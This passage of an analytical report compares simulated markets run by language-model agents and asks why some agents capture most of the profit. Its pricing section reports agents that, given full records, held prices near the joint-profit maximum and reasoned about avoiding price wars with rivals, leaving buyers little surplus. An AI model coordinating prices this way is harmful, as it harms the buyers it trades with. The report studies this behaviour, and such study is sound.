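Swapping accounts would show whether an account grows quickly because of the agent running it or because it is already large. With steady growth, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have about 36,500 after three steps and the median seller 23,300. If they swapped accounts at that point and each agent kept its own growth rate, both would finish with about 37,800. If the growth rate depended on wealth instead, the larger account should reach about 59,000 whichever model ran it.

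Experimenters could tell habits from lasting differences between agents by erasing the sales history from the prompt. Market-Bench agents' only other record of past steps is their funds and stock, so if early feedback had changed an agent's strategy, the agent should return to its opening strategy once the history is erased. Swapping the agents' money would not work as a test, because habits and lasting differences would both stay with the agent.

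When all twenty sellers are copies of one model, none is more able than the others. Their opening bids would be nearly identical, so random tie-breaks would pick the first winners. If luck at each step were independent of earlier wins, the spread between sellers would grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 2.4 times its first-step value after six steps. Faster growth would mean that money or habits had amplified the early luck.

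This experiment would need many runs and a record of who wins each one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) has a useful design, comparing parallel worlds in which language models recommend songs either independently or with information about other agents' choices. Two worlds can be equally unequal even when entirely different songs become popular in each. If different copies lead in different runs of Market-Bench, luck decides who leads, but if the same copy keeps leading, the program may give its position an advantage, for instance through the order in which it lists sellers.

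Researchers could directly measure how much extra starting money helps a seller by assigning starting funds at random. An extra 5,000 would grow to about 13,100 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate, 6,700 at GPT-4o's and 5,400 at the median seller's. Each model would have to start with different amounts across runs to separate the effect of money from the effect of the model.

Regmi and colleagues ran a similar test in their simulated town. They gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of median wealth, to 20 randomly chosen agents out of 100. Thirteen simulated days later, 96.7 percent of the advantage remained. The agents had neither spent the money nor used it to earn more, so their head start lasted without growing. The town had no supply auction, and its business owners rarely changed their prices, so Market-Bench sellers might make better use of a windfall.

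## How customers and reputation concentrate sales

A seller can pull ahead without reinvesting its earnings. A sale may bring a good review, a higher rating or a better place in a list, and any of these can attract the next customer. This loop can't occur in Market-Bench because its buyers have no memory. Other simulated markets include it, and in some of them one seller ends up with almost all the customers.

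Robert K. Merton and Harriet Zuckerman named this kind of process the Matthew effect in 1968, after the parable of the talents in the Gospel of Matthew. They were describing how well-known scientists tend to receive more recognition than obscure ones.

Reviews can concentrate sales even between identical shops. In a simple model, two such shops start with one review each, every customer leaves one review, and a customer's chance of choosing a shop equals that shop's share of the reviews so far. After 50 customers, every split from 50–0 to 0–50 is equally likely, so one shop has more than 80 percent of the customers in about 39 percent of such markets. Sales become more concentrated if customers respond more strongly to reviews; if a shop with twice as many reviews attracts four times as many customers, one shop eventually gets nearly all the new ones.

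### Two restaurants and fifty diners

In the restaurant simulation by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 also plays the 50 customers. Each morning a restaurant's agent reads its accounts and the previous day's comments, and its rival's menu, customer numbers and comments. It can then change its menu, hire a different chef or rewrite its advertisements. The customers cannot cook, so each eats at one of the restaurants every day. They differ in income, taste and health. One is very poor and wants vegan dishes, and another has diabetes and likes Indian food. Before choosing, customers see each restaurant's score, advertisement, menu and comments from earlier diners.

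A run lasts up to 15 days. The team ran the simulation nine times with customers who chose alone, which cost about $50 per run in model fees, and six times with most customers in groups, which cost about $90 per run.

In one run that the paper traces, most customers chose the first restaurant on the first day, partly because it was affordable and had a varied menu. They liked the food and gave it an average score of 7.2. The second restaurant had fewer customers, mixed comments and an average score of 6.0. On the second day, the first restaurant kept its customers and drew new ones because of its better score and comments and its revised menu. This repeated daily until the first restaurant held almost the whole market.

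The comments attracted diners and also showed the first restaurant's agent what to improve. The second restaurant's agent had little feedback to learn from, and so few diners that it could hardly tell whether a change had worked.

Restaurants copied each other in every run, but this did not prevent one from taking over in many of them. In another example from the paper, one restaurant attracted many customers with local ingredients, and its rival added them to its own menu two days later. The rival then introduced a "Fusion Bowl", which the first restaurant copied.

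The traced run does not isolate the effect of reviews, because the first restaurant also served better food from the start. Money may have played a part as well. The program scores a dish as

quality = 0.5 × (ingredient cost / price) + 0.5 × (chef's salary / 5,000)

For example, a dish with ingredients costing 6, a price of 10 and a chef paid 3,000 scores 0.6. Either paying the chef 4,000 or cutting the price to 7.5 raises the score to 0.7. A busy restaurant can more easily afford either change, so it could use its earnings to improve its food and, in turn, its reviews.

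A separate experiment on song recommendations gives cleaner evidence that early choices can outweigh merit. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* compares the choices of the first 30 agents in each simulated world with those of all later agents. When the agents saw strong popularity signals, the correlation between early and later market shares ranged from 0.79 to 0.998, depending on the model. Later shares correlated less strongly with the songs' intrinsic appeal, by an average of 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for other models. Human listeners followed intrinsic appeal more closely than early popularity, at least when songs were not listed in order of popularity.

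### How group dining reduced takeovers

One restaurant met the 80 percent definition of winner-take-all in six of the nine runs with individual diners, and in one of the six runs with groups.

In the group runs, some customers ate alone and the rest belonged to 15 groups of family, couples, friends or colleagues. Group members discussed where to eat and went with the majority, so there were about 25 separate decisions a day instead of 50. Having fewer, larger blocks of customers should make a lopsided split more likely by chance, so the drop in takeovers, if it is real, must have another explanation.

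Zhao and colleagues explain it by the reasons customers gave for their choices.

| Reason for choosing a restaurant | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| It meets core needs, such as diet or taste | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| Reputation | 29.4% | 10.7% |
| A signature dish | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| Trying something new | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Loyalty based on earlier visits | 4.6% | 16.9% |
| Affordable prices | 3.6% | 7.5% |

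Groups cared less than individuals about reputation and more about novelty, which gave the less popular restaurant a chance to show its food and collect comments. But groups also mentioned loyalty nearly four times as often. Loyalty can protect either a leader or a weaker restaurant that already has some regulars. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary customers' interest in reputation separately from group dining.

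The number of runs is also small. If group dining had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

### Reputation in a market for jobs

Reputation matters in a different way when sellers sell their labor. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a freelance platform called AI-Work. In each round, a worker either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Nobody can observe skill directly, but everyone can see a worker's reputation for each type of job.

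After a job receives a quality score y between 0 and 1, the program updates two running totals, r for good work and s for bad:

r becomes λr + y

s becomes λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older jobs count for less. The letter a stands for the market's average recent score for that type of job, and W is the weight given to that average. A new worker has no record, so its reputation starts at the market average.

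Suppose λ is 0.85, W is 1 and the average stays at 0.5. A new worker whose jobs all score 0.8 has a reputation of 0.65 after the first job and 0.69 after the second, and its reputation eventually levels off at about 0.76. More sales at the same quality therefore stop raising this kind of rating, whereas they would keep raising a count of reviews. To raise its reputation further, the worker has to improve. In most of the experiments, each job type a worker practises gives it a 10 percent chance of a gain in skill, which would take a beginner from 0.4 to 0.46.

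A good reputation is still valuable in the bidding. In the standard settings, the platform ranks bids by

reputation^0.6 / (bid / budget)^0.4

A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 would have to bid 47 percent less than a worker with 0.76 to get the same score. The platform then matches jobs and workers using these scores and the workers' preferences.

How much work a leading agent can take depends on how many jobs it may hold at once. An agent can hold more than a human freelancer because its operator can run many copies of it. Chiu and colleagues varied the limit from one job to eight. Raising it sharply increased inequality when there were few types of job, because the agents with the best reputations could accept more of the available work. The increase was much smaller when there were many types.

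The number of job types also had a large effect. The Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type, about the same as for profit in Market-Bench, and 0.24 with 64 types. Reputation in one type did not carry over to another, so workers could find separate niches. Averaging may also explain part of the decrease, because good and bad luck partly cancel out across 64 separate contests.

The workers in this test chose their actions at random, so the inequality came from luck and the platform's rules. The result is useful for judging those rules, but it does not show how concentrated a market of language models would become.

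### Ten workers with more even shares

Chiu and colleagues also ran a market with eight language models and two fixed policies. The Greedy policy bids 80 percent of the budget on the highest-paying jobs. The Specialist policy follows a fixed order of preference and bids 90 percent. Both sometimes train instead of bidding. Each market lasted 100 rounds, and the table shows averages over ten runs.

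| Worker | Share of income | Average reputation, out of 5 | Reputation in best skill | Winning bid as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 3.34 | 4.6 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 2.80 | 4.4 | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 3.06 | 4.4 | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 2.90 | 4.6 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 3.36 | 4.5 | 73% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 3.05 | 4.4 | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 3.10 | 4.6 | 76% |
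| Specialist | 7.1% | 2.82 | 4.4 | 91% |
| Greedy | 5.2% | 3.33 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 2.68 | 3.9 | 86% |

These shares are far from winner-take-most. The top four workers earned 55 percent of the income, compared with 40 percent if all workers had earned the same amount. The Gini coefficient of the averages is about 0.20, compared with 0.47 for revenue in Market-Bench. Averages can hide changes of leader between runs. The uncertainty is also large, with the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's share extending about 6 percentage points in each direction.

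The job limit explains why no single worker dominated. A worker could hold three jobs at a time, and the platform offered about 13 per round, so one worker could get at most 23 percent of them. Four workers could still have taken nearly all the jobs, but other features of the market may have prevented that. The market had four types of job, and a worker that bid without winning anything received free training in the type it most wanted. The platform then published the worker's new skill level, which fed into its reputation, so losing could improve its chances in the next round.

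Average reputation was only weakly correlated with income across the ten workers (rank correlation 0.25). GPT-OSS-120B led mainly by bidding low, winning 93 percent of its bids at little more than half the budget. Average reputation understates the value of specializing, though. GPT-5 had a low average reputation but a high one in its best skill. Greedy had the opposite profile and earned much less.

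### Buyers that take the first offer

Sales can also concentrate when buyers give the alternatives little consideration. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The team tested whether the order of the offers affected which one the agent chose.

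Depending on the model and the market, buyers accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in the mildest case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions.

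The order of the search results mattered less for the stronger models. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses almost equally often, regardless of its position in the list. The small Qwen3-4B preferred the third position, choosing it 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors. A more recent study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), found that AI shopping agents strongly favoured options listed early, so the effect of list order probably depends on the model and the task.

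Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so longer lists did not lead to more careful comparisons. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations bring in poor offers early, which the agents then accept.

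A preference for the first offer gives one business a lasting advantage only if that business is usually the fastest. If three businesses are equally likely to answer first, each will make about a third of the sales in the long run, however strong the preference. A feedback loop would also require past sales to make a business faster, for instance by paying for better computers, or to lead a platform to contact it first. Bansal and colleagues did not test for such a loop, because their markets did not change in response to earlier sales.

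### Bestsellers in a data market

Past sales influenced later buyers in a market for datasets. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, 2025), each buyer had a budget and a research goal, such as predicting basketball results. Buyers searched dataset descriptions and bought datasets that suited their goals. Sellers could add or update datasets, change prices or leave. The market began with 10 buyers and 5 sellers and ran for 40 steps. By the end, 1,149 buyers and 1,144 sellers had taken part.

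Only 365 of the sellers, about a third, made a sale. The 401 datasets that sold at least once averaged 7.5 sales each, but the most popular one, on urban air quality and weather, had 192. Even that was only 6 percent of all 3,014 purchases. Only 14 pairs of buyer and dataset involved more than one purchase, so the popular datasets sold almost entirely to different buyers.

Demand also became concentrated by subject. It was spread evenly across ten fields at first, but cybersecurity and social media dominated after step 25. Towards the end, interest in cybersecurity declined, while social media continued to grow and environmental science rose.

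Sashihara and colleagues built part of this loop into the simulation. Each new buyer had a 50 percent chance of receiving a goal based on the current bestsellers. The experiment shows what happens when popularity shapes demand, but not that language models would favor bestsellers without such a prompt. The inequality among sellers also partly reflects how long each had been in the market. As sales grew, more buyers and sellers entered, and many of the new sellers had only a few steps to find a customer.

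### When a popular seller runs out of room

Popularity can also limit itself. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers, run by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 trucking companies for 30 days. Each completed delivery could raise or lower a company's rating, and companies without deliveries received no new reviews.

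Requests can concentrate on one company before the Matthew effect begins. On the first day, before feedback from the simulated market had built up, one company attracted up to 38 of the 50 requests because the models had similar preferences when they saw similar information. Even models from different developers most often chose the same company.

The favorite could not serve all these customers. Even the largest company had room for only about four average loads a day. Each shipper listed three companies in order of preference, and when the first was full, the load went to the second or third. Prices then changed each day by the rule

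new price = old price × (1 + 0.1 × (demand / capacity − 1))

A company that received requests for three times its capacity raised its price by 20 percent, up to a fixed maximum. The higher prices led shippers to try cheap companies with no ratings. Those companies then earned reviews, and their ratings approached their true quality within the 30 days. Newcomers were not shut out for lack of a record, although theories of reputation would predict that they would be.

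Ezaki and colleagues tested several changes to the platform. Showing each company's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, their gain from the deliveries after costs. Shuffling the list, mixing models from different developers and displaying popularity had no clear effect. The popularity result differs from that of the song experiment, perhaps because a popular song never runs out or becomes more expensive.

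### How reputation differs from money

In Market-Bench, the equivalent loop runs through reinvested profit. The table compares what each market carries forward and what might weaken its concentration.

| Market | What carries forward | Who controls it | What weakens concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-Bench | Money and unsold stock | The seller | Resetting funds or capping purchases, both untested |
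| Restaurants | Scores and comments | The diners | Group dining, in a small test |
| AI-Work | Skill and a reputation for each job type | The worker and the platform's rating formula | More job types and a lower job limit |
| Data market | The list of bestsellers | The program that writes buyers' goals | Basing fewer goals on bestsellers, untested |
| Freight | Ratings and prices | The shippers and the platform's rules | Limited capacity, rising prices and showing the space left |

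The first-offer preference in Magentic Marketplace is missing from the table because nothing carried forward from one sale to the next.

A seller decides how to use its money but has to risk it to earn more. It can use a good reputation repeatedly without using it up, but customers can take that reputation away by leaving bad reviews, even if the seller has plenty of cash.

Variety limits an advantage in reputation more than an advantage in money. More job types reduced inequality in AI-Work because a reputation for one type was useless in another. Money can be spent on any good, so although Market-Bench already has eight goods, a rich seller can move its funds to whichever offers the best return. Adding more goods might help poorer sellers avoid competition, but it would not stop the richest from following them.

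Capacity limits could weaken both loops, since neither money nor reputation helps a seller that cannot take more orders. The published restaurant rules mention no limit on seating, so one restaurant could apparently serve the whole town. Limiting each restaurant to 30 diners a day would prevent a takeover under the 80 percent definition and guarantee the other restaurant at least 20 customers and their comments.

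Such a limit would not show whether the leader's advantage came from its reviews or its earnings, but hiding all scores and comments from diners would help separate the two. If one restaurant still took over about as often, better food or the money to pay for it would be a more likely cause than reputation.

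## Markets where sellers finish close together or lose together

In other simulated markets, the sellers earn similar amounts, compete their profits away or go bankrupt together, and no leading group forms. These markets differ from Market-Bench in several rules at once, but comparing them still helps narrow down the conditions required for a leading group to form.

### Three vending machines at one site

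Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and orders goods from wholesalers by email. It goes out of business if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at year's end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs its own machine at the same location. The models may trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores them separately.

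In September 2026, three recent models played four Arena games, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table compares their results in those games with their results when each ran a machine alone.

| Model | Final balance alone (six runs) | Final balance in the Arena (four games) | Change | Share of Arena profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% | 40% |
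| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% | 30% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but its 40 percent of the profit is not far above an even third. Its share was slightly smaller in the Arena than in the solo runs, where it earned 43 percent of the three models' combined profit. The Gini coefficient of profit was also lower in the Arena, at 0.07 compared with 0.11. With so few games, these decreases could be due to chance, but they give no sign that competition magnified Sol's lead.

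An earlier round was less even. A July round ended with about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site relaying a report by RuntimeWire. Kimi K3 made about 17 percent of the three sellers' combined profit, yet finished with more than six times its starting money. With three sellers, it is hard to tell a leading group from a market with one weak competitor.

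### Whether extra money can buy more customers

A richer seller in Market-Bench can bid for more of the supply, but a vending machine operator has fewer uses for money. The original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates customers by giving each product a base number of daily sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10 percent above the reference cuts sales by about 20 percent. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. Sales cannot exceed the stock in the machine, which has twelve slots.

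Money therefore helps a seller fill its slots with a good mix of products, but has little effect on sales beyond that, because the seller has only one machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run in the original test, for example, the model kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked the machine from storage. The extra goods counted towards its net worth, which was then the score, but customers could buy only what was in the machine.

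A rich seller would find it hard to ruin its rivals by pricing below cost to take their customers, since an agent that sold nothing could pay the daily fee from its $500 for 250 days.

The limits of a single machine also make steady compounding unlikely. If GPT-6 Sol's Arena balance had grown from $500 to $10,530 at a constant rate, the model would have earned about $140 in the first thirty days and $2,330 in the last thirty. With steady sales, it would have earned about $820 in each period.

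The models could still have earned more, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. The three Arena machines together finished with 1.8 times as much as GPT-6 Sol alone, so each machine's sales came only partly at the expense of the others. Andon Labs finds that the best models work at a consistent rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. A larger bank balance does little to help a model do either.

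Models can also finish far apart without competing. In the original test, nine models each ran a machine alone, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. Three others ended between $572 and $594, and the remaining four lost money. Sonnet's gain was 72 percent of the total gained by the five models that made money, about the same as the top four models' share of profit in Market-Bench.

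A top-heavy ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that the winners took business from the losers. Testing each Market-Bench model against the same scripted bidders would show how much of its profit depends on its rivals.

### Twenty-four traders and one asset

A simulated financial market shows that money can compound and competitors can still finish close together. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three markets with 24 traders each, four for each of six models. Unlike shops, the traders have no customers and buy and sell a single asset among themselves. The models are also old and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

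Each trader started with 100 in cash and four shares, and trading lasted 30 periods. Each period, cash earned 5 percent interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. The program bought back each share for 14 at the end. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, so a share bought for 14 earns the same return as cash on average.

The models' average final portfolios ranged from 668.51 for Grok-2 to 689.56 for Mistral Large, a difference of about 3 percent. Henning and colleagues call the spread moderate and conclude that the market produced no extreme winners or losers.

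A trader who never traded would have finished with about 674. The 100 in cash would have grown to 432, and the shares would have brought in about 242, including interest on the dividends. All six averages are within 2.3 percent of that total, and GPT-3.5's is 674.42.

Everyone's wealth more than quadrupled, but at the same rate, so compounding did not create a gap. A trader could outperform the others mainly by buying shares from them for less than 14 or selling them shares for more. These opportunities were small in two of the three markets, where the price stayed near 14. The third had a price bubble, but a smaller one than is typical among people. In human markets with the same rules, the average price was typically about 21 away from the asset's true value, compared with 2.4 in the mixed-model markets.

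Mixing different models did not make the outcomes more unequal. Henning and colleagues also ran markets with twenty copies of a single model, and for all six models, the copies' final portfolios varied more in those markets than in the mixed ones.

### When sellers keep prices high and when they compete them down

Sellers may finish level even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies such a market, in which firms sell identical goods. In each period, the firm with the lowest price sells 1,000 units, and firms that tie share those sales. A unit costs the firm 0.10, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. Firms cannot price below cost, run out of stock or go bankrupt.

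This is Bertrand competition, in which theory predicts low prices. Suppose two firms set prices in steps of 0.013, and both charge 0.152, four steps above cost. Each sells 500 units and makes a profit of 26. If one firm lowers its price by one step, it sells all 1,000 units and makes 39. Undercutting no longer raises profit once both firms charge 0.126, two steps above cost, because a firm makes 13 either way.

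Language models reached this outcome in some setups but not in others. Bichler and colleagues, who mainly used Gemini 3 Flash, tested one setup in which each agent chose one price per period and saw the full record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. These agents kept prices high, and buyers got only 15 percent of the surplus, the gap between what the goods cost and the most that buyers would pay.

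In a contrasting setup, each agent saw a summary of its own sales and profits at each price, but not its rival's prices. The agent assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and the program drew prices from this distribution for the next 25 or 50 periods. These agents pushed prices down almost to cost, leaving buyers with 95 percent of the surplus.

To find out which difference mattered, the team changed one feature at a time in a less extreme market, where the firms' products differ and a more expensive firm keeps some of its customers. They measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes the firms' joint profit.

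| Change to the high-price setup | Effect on the price index |
|---|---|
| Answer with probabilities instead of a single price | Stays near 1 |
| See a shorter record of past periods | No decrease |
| Hide the rival's prices | Falls by roughly half |
| Replace the record with a summary | Falls by roughly half |
| Hide the rival's prices and use a summary | Falls further |
| Also answer with probabilities, once every 50 periods | Falls to 0.13 |

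The information the agents received therefore mattered much more than the form of their answers. Their written notes suggest why. With full records and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of the notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 3 to 6 percent with summaries and hidden prices. Each setup had five runs, and results varied widely when the team changed the information, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

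Agents that keep prices high do not always share the profit equally. In a run with four agents that saw full records, all four charged the maximum price of 0.36 from period 74 on and split the profit evenly. In a run with three, the agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices again. They took 42, 34 and 23 percent of the profit over the last 100 periods.

The largest profit gaps appeared between agents that ran on the same model but had different setups. If one agent holds its price at 0.36, another can charge slightly less and take every sale. In one run, an agent that saw summaries undercut an agent that saw full records in this way and earned 86 percent of the profit over the last 100 periods. When the team used GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned on, the agent with full records earned 96 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so they show only that one model can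 produce very unequal sellers, not which setup usually wins.

A lead in this market is also easier to reverse than one in Market-Bench, because the firms carry no money or stock forward. A firm that sells nothing in one period is no weaker in the next and can undercut its rival.

### A simple model of the falling prices

Bichler and colleagues wrote a short algorithm to imitate the agents that saw summaries and updated their prices every 25 periods. They call it downward-biased belief search. The algorithm numbers the 21 prices from 0 to 20 and gives each price k a score:

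score = v − a × f − b × max(0, k − m)

Here v is the profit the price has earned recently, f reflects how often it has recently failed to sell, and m is the price the agent charged most often in the latest block of periods. The weights a and b set the size of the two penalties. The last term penalizes only prices above m, so the agent prefers the lower of two prices that have been equally profitable.

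The algorithm turns these scores into probabilities, with a small extra chance for prices just above m. It then mixes the result with the prices the agent has charged recently:

next distribution = w × recent prices + (1 − w) × search result

The weight w represents inertia: when it is high, an agent moves towards more promising prices but keeps most of its previous behavior. Suppose w is 0.8 and an agent has recently charged a certain price 10 percent of the time. If the search result gives that price a probability of 50 percent, the agent will charge it 18 percent of the time in the next block (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50).

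When the team fitted the algorithm to the agents' decisions, the penalty for failed sales was close to zero. Prices drifted down because of the penalty on higher prices. Two firms that follow this rule push each other's prices down, because the cheaper firm makes the sale and neither is much inclined to try a higher price.

The algorithm imitated the agents fairly well. When it replaced an agent, its final average price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, versus 0.033 to 0.074 for the tested alternatives. Without inertia, it undercut its rivals too often, in 81 percent of late periods versus 59 percent for the agent. The team added inertia after noticing this error, but they estimated its strength from other runs.

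Rigid habits could keep early losers from recovering in Market-Bench, but the inertia here slowed both firms equally and did not create a gap between them. A gap did open when one firm adapted faster than the other. Against four standard pricing algorithms, the language model earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit over 2,000 periods. Most of those algorithms need at least 100,000 periods to settle on competitive prices, so the model could undercut them while their prices were still high.

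### Firms that undercut one another into bankruptcy

Price competition does more damage when firms can sell at a loss. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market with five firms, all run by the same model, for 365 days. An average of 30 customers arrive each day, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms. Firms can buy as much stock as they can afford at 1 per unit. They start with 500 in cash and pay 2 a day in overhead, plus a daily tax of 5 percent on their cash. A firm whose cash falls below zero is bankrupt and leaves the market permanently.

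Unlike in Market-Bench, a firm that never traded would go bankrupt, after about 51 days by the published formula. The tax also weakens compounding, because a firm with 1,000 in cash loses 50 a day and one with 100 loses only 5.

Karten and colleagues tested three models in markets where each customer compared three firms. None of the models had special training or instructions to keep the market stable.

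| Model running the firms | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final average price (unit cost = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and most went bankrupt. A surviving firm could then charge more than three times what the goods cost, because customers had no other seller. One seller can therefore end up with the whole market by outlasting its rivals, even if it was not good at making a profit. Some markets may have had no winner. Each model had three runs with five firms, so a bankruptcy rate of 87 percent corresponds to 13 of 15 firms, which leaves two survivors for three markets.

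The Sonnet firms all survived under the same rules, but they earned little. If each customer bought one unit at 1.94 and the firms shared the customers equally, each firm would make about 3.6 a day after overhead. At that profit, the tax would keep each firm's cash from staying above about 73.

The team told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did, and showed them their most successful past days. This helped only when customers compared few firms. When each customer saw only one firm, treating three of the five firms this way was enough to cut bankruptcies to between 13 and 20 percent. But more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model when customers compared all five, even if all five were treated this way.

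Training had a larger effect. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score, to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. During training, overall survival rose from 21 to 87 percent, and the average price settled near 2. Survival among untrained rivals in the same markets also rose, from 0 to 68 percent. The team attributes these results to the trained firms not following their rivals' price cuts, which stopped prices from spiralling down.

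The survival figures for training cannot be compared with the bankruptcy rates in the table, because training runs lasted only 32 days. If the starting cash and charges were the same, a firm could survive that long by doing nothing. The untrained firms must have failed by spending money on goods they sold at a loss or not at all. A year-long test would show whether the trained firms can stay in business.

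### Comparing the conditions

The table sets these markets beside three from earlier sections. "All-or-nothing" means that a slightly better offer can win a whole order or sale.

| Market | Sellers | Scarce stock | All-or-nothing allocation | Money carried forward | Unequal models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-Bench | 20 | For some goods | Yes, when buying stock | Yes | Yes | A few sellers take most of the profit |
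| Restaurants | 2 | No | No | Yes, along with reviews | No | One takes over in 7 of 15 runs |
| AI-Work | 10 | Jobs are limited | Yes, for each job | No, but reputation and skill are | Yes | Fairly even |
| Vending-Bench Arena | 3 | No | No, judging by the solo version | Yes | Yes | Fairly even in September, less so in July |
| Asset market | 24 | Fixed number of shares | No | Yes, at the same rate for all | Yes | Nearly equal |
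| Identical goods | 2 to 4 | No | Yes | No | No, but some setups differ | Equal or very unequal, depending on the setups |
| Agent Bazaar | 5 | No | Yes, for each customer | Yes, less a daily tax | No | All survive or most go bankrupt |

No single condition in the table guarantees that agents will finish far apart. Money carries forward in the asset market, but the traders finished almost level. The cheapest firm gets every sale in the market for identical goods, but four agents shared the profit equally there. Unequal models still finished fairly close together in the September Arena games. Agents can also finish far apart when they run on the same model, as two copies of GPT-4 did in the restaurant simulation.

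A combination of two conditions is a better candidate explanation. In Market-Bench and the restaurant simulation, one seller's success takes stock or customers from the others and also helps that seller succeed again. The asset market and the Arena mostly lack the first effect, and the market for identical goods lacks the second. AI-Work and Agent Bazaar have both, but AI-Work limits how many jobs a worker can hold, and Agent Bazaar taxes cash. Those rules may explain why some of their markets stayed fairly even, although the Sonnet firms' pricing clearly mattered too.

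The evidence for this explanation is weak because the markets differ in many ways and few experiments changed one condition at a time. No experiment in the table varied only the scarcity of stock or only whether sellers could keep their money.

Experiments have come closer to isolating two other conditions. Bichler and colleagues kept the same kind of agent but switched from a market where a firm that charges more keeps some customers to one where it loses them all. Prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. However, they compared prices rather than how profit was divided, and the two markets also had different costs. Henning and colleagues compared markets with one model to markets with six, but the number of traders also changed, from 20 to 24.

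The number of sellers has not been tested as a separate cause. The three-agent and four-agent markets in which the agents saw full records differed only in size, but each was run only once. Market-Bench always had twenty sellers, so it is unknown whether a leading group would form among five or ten.

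## What profit says about an agent's ability

Replacing one seller in a market changes how much the others can earn. Profit in a shared market is therefore a relative score, even though a sum of money looks absolute. An agent can follow the same strategy in two markets and make a large profit in one and nothing in the other.

### The same bids against a stronger rival

In this invented example, sellers A, B and C bid for the 133 units of a standard good in Market-Bench. The reserve price is 150, and each seller can resell every unit at 200. Seller D then joins and outbids them all.

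| Seller | Bid | Result before D joins | Result after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 units at 155 | 60 units, profit 2,700 | 33 units, profit 1,485 |
| B | 60 units at 153 | 60 units, profit 2,820 | Nothing |
| C | 60 units at 151 | 13 units, profit 637 | Nothing |
| D | 100 units at 160 | | 100 units, profit 4,000 |

A's profit falls by 45 percent, although its bid and retail price have not changed. Its bid efficiency falls from 0.97 to 0.53, so bid efficiency, like profit, depends on rivals. B did best of the three at first because it won as many units as A for less money. Once D is bidding, B earns nothing and A is ahead, so neither A nor B is the better bidder in both markets.

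Weak rivals can raise an agent's profit. Qwen3 30B-A3B never won any stock in Market-Bench, so the other nineteen sellers shared everything sold at auction. A competent bidder in its place would probably have lowered some of their profits without making any of them worse at trading. Adding a twenty-first seller would also affect the scores by reducing each seller's starting funds from 22,500 to 21,429, because the program divides a fixed sum among the sellers.

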